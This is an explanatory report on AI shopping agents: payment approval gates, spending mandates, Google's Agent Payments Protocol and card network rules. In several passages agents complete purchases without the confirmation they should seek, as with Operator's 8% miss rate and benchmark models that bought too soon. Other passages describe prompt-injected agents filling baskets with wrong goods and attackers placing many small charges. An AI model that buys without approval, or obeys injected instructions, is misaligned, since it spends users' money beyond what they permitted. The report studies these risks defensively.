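# AI agents that buy and pay: independent action against legal compliance, oversight and disclosure

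## AI agents that buy and pay, and the rules they meet

A transacting agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can buy, sell or pay as part of it. An assistant that compares hotels, picks a room, fills in the booking form and charges a card is a transacting agent, but a chatbot that only recommends a hotel is not. Standing orders and subscription renewals have moved money without a human click for decades, but they repeat one fixed instruction, whereas a transacting agent decides what to buy and from whom. Most of the legal difficulty comes from that discretion.

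By late 2026 several companies offered consumers AI agents that buy and pay. Meta's personal agent, Muse, pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payment company Stripe, and OpenAI launched a ChatGPT wallet in November. Businesses also use agents for tasks such as settling routine invoices. But the law on contracts, card payments and refunds developed on the assumption that a person decides to pay at a particular moment. It is unclear how far an agent can act alone before that assumption fails, and what developers, payment firms and regulators can put in its place.

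### Three forms of delegation

*When AI Clicks "Pay"* (Earp-Thomas, 2026), an article for the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes three arrangements, under slightly different names from those used here. In assisted shopping, the AI tool finds and compares products and may fill the cart, but the user approves the payment before any money moves. This was the most common arrangement in early 2026. In conditional buying, the user sets conditions in advance and the agent pays once they are met. The standard example is a price tracker that buys when the price falls far enough. In open delegation, the user states a goal, and the agent finds and carries out whatever transactions serve it, with no human decision at the time of payment.

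A user might ask an agent to buy running shoes for under $120, delivered by Friday. In assisted shopping, the agent finds a pair at $112 and the user presses a button to buy it. In conditional buying, the user has already chosen the model, size and shop, and the agent waits for the price to drop below $120 before buying. In open delegation, the agent has only the user's request and chooses the brand, shop and delivery option itself.

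### The autonomy scale

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a finer measure. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to work without the user's involvement, and it names each of its five levels after the user's remaining role.

| Level | User's role | What the user still does | The shoe purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The user browses, and the agent summarises reviews |
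| L2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work, and can take over at any time | The agent searches shops while the user edits the shortlist |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback; the agent leads | The agent asks about width and colour, then narrows the field |
| L4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | The agent picks a pair and asks for a yes before paying |
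| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent buys, and the user finds out from the log |

On this view, autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. In their example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy but low agency.

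The price tracker is a similar case. It pays without anyone watching, which puts it close to L5, but it can buy only one shoe at one shop. An agent with open delegation may sit at the same level and choose from the whole internet. The legal position of a purchase therefore depends on both the agent's level and how much the user had decided beforehand, which the scale does not record.

Others nonetheless use the scale. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that organisations build in-house, adopts it and calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) places existing chat assistants at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5.

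### One purchase, from search to dispute

The shoe purchase has five main parties: the user, the developer of the agent, the shop, the card network that carries the payment, and the issuer (the bank or card company that gave the user the card). A payment processor such as Stripe often stands between the agent and the shop.

The search involves the user, the developer and every shop whose site the agent opens. Gap and Coach let agents browse their catalogues but not complete a purchase, according to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox*. An agent may also find a fake shop. After the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, fraudsters copied its website, and a scam-checking service found some of the copies in ChatGPT's answers to shoppers. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security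 think tank, concludes that fraudsters now need only fool the AI tool. These cases raise the legal questions of whether a shop must give agents access to its site and whether the developer is liable if an agent sends a user to a fake shop.

The agent then has to choose a product on the user's behalf. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call such an agent a proxy consumer and point out that people cannot spell out all their preferences, just as they cannot write a contract for every contingency. The shoe request leaves out the width, the running surface and the returns policy, and it is unclear whether the $120 includes tax and delivery. A pair of trail shoes at $119 would meet the request but would not suit someone who runs on roads. Whether such a purchase falls within the user's instruction is a legal question between the user and the developer, and later perhaps the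 shop.

Visa measured how well models cope with such gaps in a benchmark it released in November 2026. It gave 22 models three attempts at each of 15 shopping tasks, with a customer who left some requirements unsaid. The model had to draw these out in conversation and buy nothing if no product fitted. Models failed 42.8% of the runs, and 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase, or about 23% of all runs. Some of those purchases may have been the right product, because Visa also failed models that had not asked enough to justify their choice. The best models passed 82.2% of attempts and the worst 28.9%. Models passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time. Visa has an interest in the subject because it sells services for agent payments, but that does not easily explain the inconsistency between attempts.

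Before it can pay, the agent usually has to accept the shop's terms of sale. Earp-Thomas leaves open whether a user has agreed to those terms if the agent clicks "I agree" on a site the user has never seen, and advises shops to make sure that either a human accepts the terms or the user has expressly allowed the agent to do so. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that Target instead changed its terms so that an agent's purchases count as authorised by the shopper. That clause can bind a shopper who personally accepted Target's terms. But if only the agent accepted them, the clause's effect depends on whether the agent's actions bind the shopper, which is the question the clause is meant to settle.

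Payment involves the card network and the issuer. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse can use the payment method the user has saved with Link; elsewhere, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. The issuer must then establish whether the agent is genuine and acting for this customer (authentication), and whether the customer empowered it to make this kind of purchase for this amount (authorisation). British law allows a payer to consent in advance, without approving each transaction, but RUSI finds the rules unclear on how far such consent extends. Permission to pay known suppliers at verified bank details is much narrower than permission to choose the recipient, and a user's right to a refund can depend on which permission they gave.

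Suppose a user tells an agent to buy shoes that will arrive by Friday, and they arrive on Monday. If the agent chose a delivery option that promised Friday, the shop broke its promise and the user has an ordinary complaint against the seller. If the agent chose the cheaper option of three to five days, the shop did what it agreed to do. Only the agent was told about the Friday deadline, so any complaint is against the agent's developer. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of what the user asked for and what the agent ordered.

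If the user disputes the charge, all five parties may become involved. If an agent misreads a preference and buys something more expensive, Earp-Thomas expects the customer to call the charge unauthorised and the bank and the shop to call it a valid purchase through an agent. Companies have begun to address such disputes in their contracts, but they assign responsibility differently. NDTV Profit reports that Best Buy's terms make customers responsible for what their agents do, whereas American Express covers eligible charges that result from an agent's error. A runner whose agent bought the wrong shoes could have to pay for them or be fully covered, depending on the card and the shop.

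### What a human check costs and what it produces

In assisted shopping, the user looks at the $112 pair of shoes and taps to approve the purchase. The tap takes a few seconds, but the request may wait until the user next picks up the phone, and in a sale the shoes may be gone by then. The tap also matters legally because it gives consent to a specific amount, shop and time, and leaves a record that the shop and the issuer can produce later. If the developer removes the tap, the user saves time, but everyone else has to look for the consent in an earlier, vaguer instruction and for the record in the agent's logs.

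Fraud control also depends on a human taking part in the transaction. The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways* summarises a study from Riskified, a company that sells fraud prevention to shops. According to the study, most fraud controls were built around a human checkpoint, which disappears when an agent makes the purchase. When Riskified tested an earlier OpenAI checkout inside ChatGPT, 34% of the data that fraud models typically use was missing, and orders went through that Riskified thought a competent system would have declined. Riskified has a commercial interest in this finding, but the mechanism is plausible because a shop learns less about a buyer who never visits its site.

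Autonomy and compliance can be compatible. Approving a purchase with a tap provides little oversight if the user has stopped reading the requests, and Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping among the open problems of L4. A clear limit can partly replace such checks and let the agent do more. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). Link users still had to approve every purchase in October 2026, but Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026) reports that Stripe's list of future features included budgets that would make individual approval unnecessary.

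Our runner could name three shops, one model and a ceiling of $120 including delivery, then sleep while the agent waits for a price cut. This permission is narrower than the original request but much easier to prove. But the limits have to match the risk. A $120 ceiling won't stop the agent from buying from a copycat shop that charges $90. The list of shops will, provided the agent can tell the real sites from the copies.

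### How much agents bought in 2026

AI agents account for very little of online shopping. ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that consumers ordered about $20 million of goods and services through agents using Link between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe processed about $40 billion in payments over the same days a year earlier, so the agents' share was about 0.05%. The true share is somewhat higher because Link carries only part of the agent purchases that pass through Stripe. Unless Stripe dropped its approval rule after October, the figure covers almost only assisted shopping, with next to no open delegation.

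Broader estimates are larger but still small. The consultancy Bain estimates that agents account for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). At Uber, about 500 of some 320 million trips and orders in the last week of October came through AI agents, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Salesforce, a business software company, found that about 8% of shoppers had used an agent to buy something, according to KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. This need not conflict with Bain's estimate, since many people can try an agent once without raising agents' share of sales much.

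Spending by AI agents is growing fast from a very small base. iProUP reports that agents spent 95% more through Link on Black Friday than on the Friday before, and that one buyer in three was using an agent for the first time. Mastercard's chief executive told investors that agent volumes were rising week by week but were not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026).

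Some of the most quoted figures on AI shopping do not measure purchases made by agents. Shopify's *Entrepreneurship in Action* (2026) reports that orders from AI channels were 6.6 times those of the year before, but "AI channels" are not the same as agents that pay. Adobe recorded a 91% rise in AI traffic to American retail sites on Cyber Monday. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) explains that Adobe counts clicks on links from AI tools, so its figure includes shoppers who follow a chatbot's link and then enter their card number themselves.

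Most consumers still want to review a purchase before an agent makes it. In a survey by the identity company Okta, cited by Digiday, 31% said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without their review, and 41% said they would not allow it. Among early adopters, 62% said they would allow it.

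## Asking the user to approve each purchase

An approval gate is a point where an agent must stop until the user confirms a specific action. Both OpenAI and Meta built their consumer agents around such a gate in 2026. The gate can fail if the agent pays without asking or the user approves a purchase without checking it.

### A purchase through ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet is for dots, OpenAI's personal agents, which run on their own cloud computers and keep working after the user closes the app.

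The user adds a card once. Business Today's *Is OpenAI bringing ChatGPT Wallet to India?* (2026) explains that the user can start in the settings or ask a dot for help. Either way, the user enters the card number in a separate secure form, and OpenAI advises against typing it into the chat. The bank may run its own check before OpenAI saves the card.

The user then asks the dot to buy something, such as the running shoes at $112. The dot finds them, adds them to the basket and stops. The user sees the shop, the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network issues a payment token only after this approval, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. The token is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The shop charges the token through its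 normal checkout, and the charge goes to the real card. Perez reports in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* that the dot passes on the delivery address and contact details. Each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*.

Most of the protection comes from the order of these steps, because the dot has no card number to spend until the user approves. If a web page contains a prompt injection (hidden text that an agent mistakes for an instruction), the dot might fill the basket with the wrong goods, but it could not pay for them through Wallet unless the user approved that basket.

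CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) points out that the shop must still confirm the order after the user approves it. OpenAI warns that fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate agent purchases. A record of approval therefore does not prove that a sale took place. For example, a runner could approve a pair of shoes at night and find in the morning that the shop never accepted the order.

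OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the product as the first wallet that hides the card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. Dellinger, in *ChatGPT Is Ready to Reach Into Your Wallet*, is unimpressed because Apple's and Google's wallets already use tokens and keep the card's rewards and protections. He is right about the payment technology, but a fingerprint is weaker evidence of what the buyer wanted when a dot has filled the basket. Someone who pays with a phone has usually just chosen the goods, whereas someone who approves a dot's basket may be seeing them for the first time.

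Published descriptions of the approval screen list the shop, items, total and card, but not the delivery date. If the dot chose slower delivery, a runner who needed the shoes by Friday could check every listed detail and still approve the wrong order.

At launch, only American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which costs at least $100 a month, could use Wallet, and they had to be 18 or older and hold an eligible US-issued card. On 2 December OpenAI extended it to American subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Dots became available to Plus subscribers worldwide on the same day, so those outside the US now have an agent that can shop but no Wallet to pay with. Users must still approve every Wallet purchase.

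### What a dot may do before it asks

Most of a dot's work on a purchase happens before payment, when other controls apply. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules for taking action, settings called Custom Rules, and a separate check before a dot acts. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) reports that Custom Rules let users decide which actions a dot may take independently, which need approval, and which it may never take. For example, a runner might let the dot compare prices freely but require approval before it writes to a seller.

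Dots also look for useful information without being asked, which OpenAI calls proactive research. According to OpenAI's help pages, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, a dot in this mode can read permitted sources and save private notes, but its research tools cannot directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser. Neither the dot nor the user's Custom Rules can override these restrictions. During this research, a dot could therefore learn from a shop's email that the shoes had become cheaper, but it could not open the shop's website and order them.

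When the user assigns a task, however, the dot can use its own browser. OpenAI gives the example of a television whose price drops by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot notices the sale, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves, so the user decides only whether to make the claim.

If a system relies on the agent's own judgement, the agent may not ask the user about a request it has misunderstood. The separate check can catch some of these cases, provided it does not misinterpret the request in the same way. Dots also have an emergency control. OpenAI's safeguards pause or stop the work if they detect malicious instructions or behaviour, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*.

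The underlying model has its own instructions about when to ask, set out in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on a revised version, reports that a model should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection. The revision also lets users explicitly override the principle of controlling side effects, which they previously could not do. Thezvi regrets this change but allows that it may make little practical difference, given what users could already permit. Instructions can weaken a model's default of asking, whereas Wallet's gate is a condition of payment.

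### Cards already saved with shops

A dot can also pay without Wallet. It can sign in to websites with passwords stored in services such as 1Password, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Many people save a card with the shops they use, and once signed in, the dot can pay with it.

Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* calls these "approved purchases" but mentions the biometric check only for Wallet. The approval therefore appears to be the ordinary one under the dot's action rules, in which the dot asks and the user answers. It is unclear whether a user could set the Custom Rules to let a dot make such purchases without asking.

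In a Wallet purchase, the network withholds the token until the user approves. With a saved card, the shop already has everything it needs to charge the customer, so a dot that wrongly presses the order button will probably complete the purchase. The shop sees an order from a customer's own account, and the issuer sees a familiar charge. The payment doesn't show whether a person approved it, so anyone who wants to know has to check the dot's history. A user who wants the stricter Wallet check can remove the saved cards from their shop accounts.

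### Muse and Amazon's automatic buying

Meta's Muse works much like Wallet, and Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) compares the two on how Wallet checks each purchase. Link, the wallet Muse pays through, can also supply a single-use card, so OpenAI's claim to be first depends on fairly small differences. Muse also matters more in practice for now because it has over 10 million users, and Perez reports that shopping has become one of the top activities in the app.

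Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, can instead buy a product without asking the customer to confirm before it pays. Amazon introduced this automatic buying in November 2025. The customer sets a target price, and Rufus places the order with the customer's default card and address when the price falls to that level. The customer can cancel afterwards. This conditional buying works because Amazon controls the shop, the product page and the checkout, which leaves Rufus little room to misunderstand which product the customer meant.

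| Way of paying | When the user approves | What blocks a payment without approval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | Before each purchase, with a biometric or similar check | The card network issues no token |
| Dot with a card saved at a shop | Before the purchase, apparently under the dot's action rules | OpenAI's rules and its separate check on the dot |
| Muse through Link | Before each purchase, with a similar check | Link's approval step |
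| Amazon's automatic buying | Once, when setting the target price | Only the product and price the customer set |

### How reliably agents ask

Where the payment system does not enforce the user's approval, the user depends on the agent to recognise when it should stop and ask. OpenAI tested this for Operator, a browser agent it released in January 2025, on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The Operator system card, OpenAI's report on the agent's tests and safeguards, states that Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have.

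A miss rate of 8% is tolerable for a single purchase but not for regular use. If it applied equally and independently to every purchase, a user who made 20 purchases would have about an 81% chance that the agent completed at least one without asking for approval. Real misses are unlikely to be so evenly spread. An agent may always ask at a familiar checkout but repeatedly fail to ask on a site where the order button has an unusual label. An average over 20 categories hides this pattern.

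The same system card reports that OpenAI ran Operator on 100 ordinary consumer tasks without confirmations or its other safeguards and found 13 errors. The user could easily have reversed eight of them, but the other five were irreversible or potentially serious, including an email to the wrong person and a wrong food order. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT agent, which followed in July 2025, to ask before making a purchase and to refuse some riskier tasks, such as bank transfers.

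These results are dated. Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model, and probably ask more reliably than Operator did. But some models in Visa's shopping benchmark bought before they had asked the customer enough questions, which is a reason for caution. Visa tested whether models asked about missing preferences, not whether they asked for permission to pay, but both require an agent to recognise that a decision belongs to the user.

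### Whether users read what they approve

People learn to dismiss messages that are nearly always harmless, an effect known as approval fatigue. Some of the best evidence comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings about insecure connections, while Firefox users clicked through 33%. The two browsers had different users and showed their warnings in different situations, so design cannot explain the whole gap. Still, the result is evidence that people do not ignore every warning, whatever its design.

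The nearest figure for AI agents comes from programming. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the permission requests they received. A high approval rate doesn't show whether users read the requests carefully or not at all. If an agent is right 98% of the time, a user who studies every request will still approve about 98% of them. A better test would mix wrong orders in with right ones and measure how often users rejected the wrong ones.

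Purchase requests are also less frequent than a coding agent's and easier to judge. A coding agent may ask dozens of times in an afternoon about commands that the user only half understands, whereas most shoppers can tell whether a pair of shoes is the wrong colour. A fingerprint check adds a short pause, but it proves only that the right person approved, not that they read the screen. Approval fatigue is likely to get worse as people hand over groceries and other routine orders, where a basket may contain 40 items and they may check only that the total looks about right.

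Developers can respond by asking less often. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* said dots would ask less often for permission the user had already given, but would still need approval for every purchase. This should leave users with more attention for the requests that matter. It also makes each earlier approval more important, because the dot has to judge whether a new action falls within it. For example, a user who let a dot email one shop about a return may not have meant to let it email every shop.

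### Pausing and stopping an agent

Some users prefer to watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found this pattern among users of Claude Code. New users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users were still paying attention, as they interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

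OpenAI added an activity view to dots in December, which lets users follow tasks in progress and stop them. Operator was stricter on sensitive sites such as email, where it paused if the user became inactive or left the page. Pausing like this works for tasks the user is willing to watch, but not for a dot meant to shop overnight.

Stopping an agent also works less well for purchases than for programming. A programmer can often undo a bad change, but a payment may go through seconds after the agent places the order. If the user presses stop after that, the order stands until the user cancels it or returns the goods. A stop button is therefore most useful against an agent that keeps buying, because it can prevent further purchases.

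### When an interruption is worth its cost

The agent should ask the user to approve a purchase when p × L exceeds c, where p is the chance that the agent has made an error, L is the loss that the user could not recover, and c is the burden of interrupting the user.

Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time, none of the money spent on a wrong purchase can be recovered, and an interruption takes time and attention worth $0.50 to the user. The agent should then ask only about purchases above $25, because that is where the expected loss exceeds $0.50. The expected loss is $2 on a $100 purchase and $0.20 on a $10 purchase, so the agent should ask only about the first.

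The rule depends on how much the user could lose, which may be less than the price. If the runner can return a $100 pair of shoes for $8 in postage, the expected loss falls to $0.16 and the agent no longer needs to ask. A non-refundable $100 concert ticket still needs approval. The error rate matters just as much. If there is a 30% chance that an unfamiliar site is a fake shop, the expected loss on a $90 pair is $27. An agent that applied the 2% average to every shop would badly underestimate that loss. If the error rate were 23%, the share of runs in Visa's benchmark that ended in a failed purchase, the threshold would drop to about $2, though that share probably overstates real errors.

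Delay, by contrast, can raise the threshold. Suppose the shoes are in a flash sale, with a 10% chance that the runner will lose a $30 discount while the request waits on a locked phone. That expected loss of $3 brings the cost of the interruption to $3.50 and raises the threshold to $175.

The basic rule also assumes that the user catches every error. If the user catches only half, asking prevents half as much loss and the threshold doubles to $50. If the user approves without reading, asking prevents nothing and is never worth the interruption. Asking more often can make each question less valuable if the user starts to check less carefully, and the rule doesn't account for this because it applies to one purchase at a time. For the same reason, it doesn't limit total losses. If an attacker controls the agent and places forty $10 purchases, each may fall below the threshold, but the user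 loses $400. A sensible version of the rule would also count what the agent had spent since the user last looked.

### Who benefits from the approval

Approval is a way to catch mistakes, and it also produces evidence that can change who pays for the mistakes that remain. The rule accounts only for the first effect.

In the earlier example of a $100 purchase, the error rate is 2% and the user catches half the errors. For clarity, this example assumes that the issuer or the developer bears the whole loss if the user has not approved the purchase, and that the user bears it all if they have. Without an approval step, the expected loss is $2, and the user bears none of it. With one, the expected loss falls to $1, but the user bears all of it, plus the $0.50 cost of being interrupted. The total cost therefore falls from $2 to $1.50, while the user's share rises from nothing to $1.50.

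Actual refund rules are less extreme than this. Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as one over defective shoes, even if the user approved the purchase. The lack of an approval record could also help someone who never approved a fraudulent charge. But a user who approved the wrong size would struggle to claim that the charge was unauthorised. The example shows why a developer might want an approval gate even when the user doesn't, and why a gate can be good for everyone taken together but bad for the user.

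Critics of human oversight have described this problem in other fields. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people often blame someone nearby who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A shopper who approves a basket of 40 groceries is in a similar position. The agent chose the shop, compared the products and decided what to put on the screen, but the record shows that the shopper approved the purchase with a fingerprint. Best Buy's terms go further by making customers responsible for what their agents do.

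OpenAI also runs the system that holds the record. Dellinger reports that Wallet collects details of shops, items, prices and delivery, though OpenAI says it will not sell them or share them for targeted advertising. If the user and OpenAI disagreed about a purchase, OpenAI would hold much of the evidence. A fairer record would keep the original request with the approved basket, so the runner could prove the Friday deadline as well as the $112 total.

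Developers still have good reasons to require approval. The user knows things that no one else knows, such as whether they run on roads or trails, and can use that knowledge in a quick look at the basket. Approval also protects the user if an attacker takes over the agent, which better shopping skills alone would not do. Many people do not yet trust agents with money. Dellinger cites an American Bankers Association survey in which 77% of respondents were concerned about letting an AI agent make payments, and 61% said they were unlikely to let one manage their bank balances on its own in the next year. The record of the approval can also help the user if the shop sends something different from what they approved.

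The criticism is therefore strongest where the screen hides the error or the basket is too long to check, and weak where the user could have rejected the order at a glance, as with a single pair of shoes in the wrong colour. Developers could address much of the criticism by showing the user's original conditions beside the order and marking any that the agent had not met. They could also accept responsibility for errors that a reasonable user would not have noticed.

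OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, categories or time periods, rather than keep asking them about each one. The user would then make one decision about a class of purchases before the agent had chosen any of them.

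## Permission given in advance: spending limits, mandates and payment tokens

Suppose the runner gives the agent a narrow permission on Monday evening (one model, three shops, $120 including delivery) and the agent places the order on Tuesday night. Nobody would have approved the order when it was placed, so the shop and the issuer would need proof of what the runner allowed and a way to check the order against it.

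A mandate can serve as proof of what the user permitted, and software at the shop, the wallet or the card network can compare the purchase with it. A payment token can also carry its own limit, and any charge above that limit fails.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for mandates, in September 2025. In April 2026 it released version 0.2 and handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The new version added support for purchases made while the user is away, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group that now develops the protocol, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue on online payments* (2026).

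AP2 divides a purchase among five roles. The first three are the shopping agent, the shop and the shop's payment processor. The fourth is the credential provider, usually a digital wallet, which holds the user's payment details and releases a token. The fifth is the trusted surface, a screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate. One company may fill several roles. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* bars language models from running the trusted surface and requires ordinary code to carry out every check. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that nobody can yet reliably prevent prompt injection, so the design treats every agent as a possible attacker.

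Each purchase has two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while the Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, card network and payment processor. This split limits what each company learns. In principle, a shop selling the shoes for $112 doesn't learn that the runner would have paid $120, unless it also processes its own payments.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has not yet found, and a closed mandate covers one specific basket at one price.

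### The runner's mandate, field by field

The runner would sign the two open mandates below on Monday. The field names come from AP2, and the values are examples. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and the code changes if anyone alters the document.

| Mandate | Field | The runner's value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Type (`vct`) | `mandate.checkout.open.1` | Identifies an open Checkout Mandate and its version |
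| Checkout | Goods (`checkout.line_items`) | One pair of the chosen road shoe in size 9, with each shop's product number | Rules out other models, sizes and quantities |
| Checkout | Shops (`checkout.allowed_merchants`) | The three shops, with names, identifiers and web addresses | Rules out other sellers |
| Payment | Type (`vct`) | `mandate.payment.open.1` | Identifies an open Payment Mandate and its version |
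| Payment | Amount (`payment.amount_range`) | US dollars, maximum 12000 | Caps the total at $120, in cents |
| Payment | Payees (`payment.allowed_payees`) | The same three shops | Stops the money from going elsewhere |
| Payment | Card (`payment.allowed_payment_instruments`) | The runner's card ending in 1234 | Rules out other cards and accounts |
| Payment | Link (`payment.reference`) | Hash of the open Checkout Mandate | Ties the money to this order |
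| Payment | Payment date (`payment.execution_date`) | No later than Wednesday | Limits when the money may move |
| Both | Agent's key (`cnf`) | The agent's public key | Stops anyone else from using the mandate |
| Both | Start and expiry (`iat`, `exp`) | Monday 20:00, Wednesday 23:59 | Ends the permission if the agent finds nothing |
| Neither | Delivery by Friday | No standard field | Nobody checks it |

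The last row shows a serious omission for this runner. AP2 has a field for the date of payment but none for the date of delivery. Developers can define new conditions, but a shop or wallet must reject any condition its software does not recognise. That default is safe, but it would limit an agent with a "by Friday" condition to shops that already support it.

One of the documentation's examples has the same problem. A user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The spending limit fits in the amount field, but there is no standard field for "close to the main stage".

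The amount field takes whole cents, but an example in the documentation shows a maximum of 100.50. The budget field has an example of 1000.00, apparently in dollars. A developer who confused the two units could turn a $120 limit into $12,000.

### How the agent uses the mandate

The agent drafts both open mandates and restates its interpretation of the task to the runner. The runner reads the mandates on the trusted surface and confirms them with a fingerprint or a similar check.

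On Tuesday night one of the shops cuts the price to $112, delivery included. The agent fills a basket and the shop signs it, which commits the shop to the contents and the price. The agent then writes two closed mandates. The closed Checkout Mandate contains the signed basket and its hash. The closed Payment Mandate contains the same hash, the shop's name, the amount (11200, in cents) and the card. The agent signs both with its own key and attaches the open mandates, so that each recipient can compare the purchase with the runner's conditions.

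The credential provider checks the Payment Mandates and releases a token only if they pass. The shop then checks the Checkout Mandates against the basket and starts the charge. Its processor confirms that the token belongs to that basket. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the runner is present, the open mandates are unnecessary because the runner sees the final basket and approves the closed mandates directly, much as in ChatGPT Wallet. A shop that doubts whether it can meet an absent user's conditions can also require the user to approve the final purchase directly.

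| Document | Who signs if the user is present | Who signs if the user is absent | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Not needed | The user, or the developer for the user | The shop |
| Open Payment Mandate | Not needed | The user, or the developer for the user | Credential provider, network and processor |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The user, or the developer for the user | The agent | The shop |
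| Closed Payment Mandate | The user, or the developer for the user | The agent | Credential provider, network and processor |

Whether the user or the developer signs the mandate matters in a dispute. Under AP2, the user can sign with a digital credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank. Alternatively, the developer can show the mandate on its own screen, collect the user's approval and sign with its own key. The second arrangement is simpler, but the signature proves only that the developer vouched for the runner's approval. That may satisfy the shop, but it is weak evidence if the runner and the developer disagree.

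Both mandates include the list of allowed shops, and the second copy provides most of the protection against fraud. A fake shop will not reject an order because its own name is missing from the Checkout Mandate. The credential provider has no such conflict of interest and can refuse to release a token for a shop outside the list. But no company on the payment side has to check the goods, so that check depends on the shop.

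If the runner complains later, the issuer can use the hash to match the two mandates. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep them, how an issuer gets the Checkout Mandate from the shop, or who wins the dispute. If the signed basket includes the delivery option, as it does in the documentation's example, it could show that the agent chose standard delivery, but the mandate would not record the Friday deadline.

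### The card networks' rules

AP2 is voluntary, but a card network can make rules a condition of taking card payments. Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). A legal alert on Mondaq lists four duties for companies whose agents place orders for users. They must register with Visa, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep detailed records of each transaction. A developer that gave every agent a $1,000 limit would presumably breach the third duty if the runner had allowed only $120.

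The alert reports that Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance for agent payments, but details only Visa's requirements. Visa requires developers to join its agent registry and use its token service and passkeys. Mastercard's Agent Pay also requires agents to register, and its tokens create a record linking each purchase to an agent, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

They differ more in how they establish what the user wanted. Visa compares an attempted purchase with the request the customer typed, as PPC Land reports, and ties each token to one customer, card, app and device. PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe* adds that a token can carry spending controls. Comparing a purchase with free text could catch mistakes that AP2's fields miss, such as trail shoes bought for a road runner. But software has to interpret that text, and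 it may make the same mistake as the agent.

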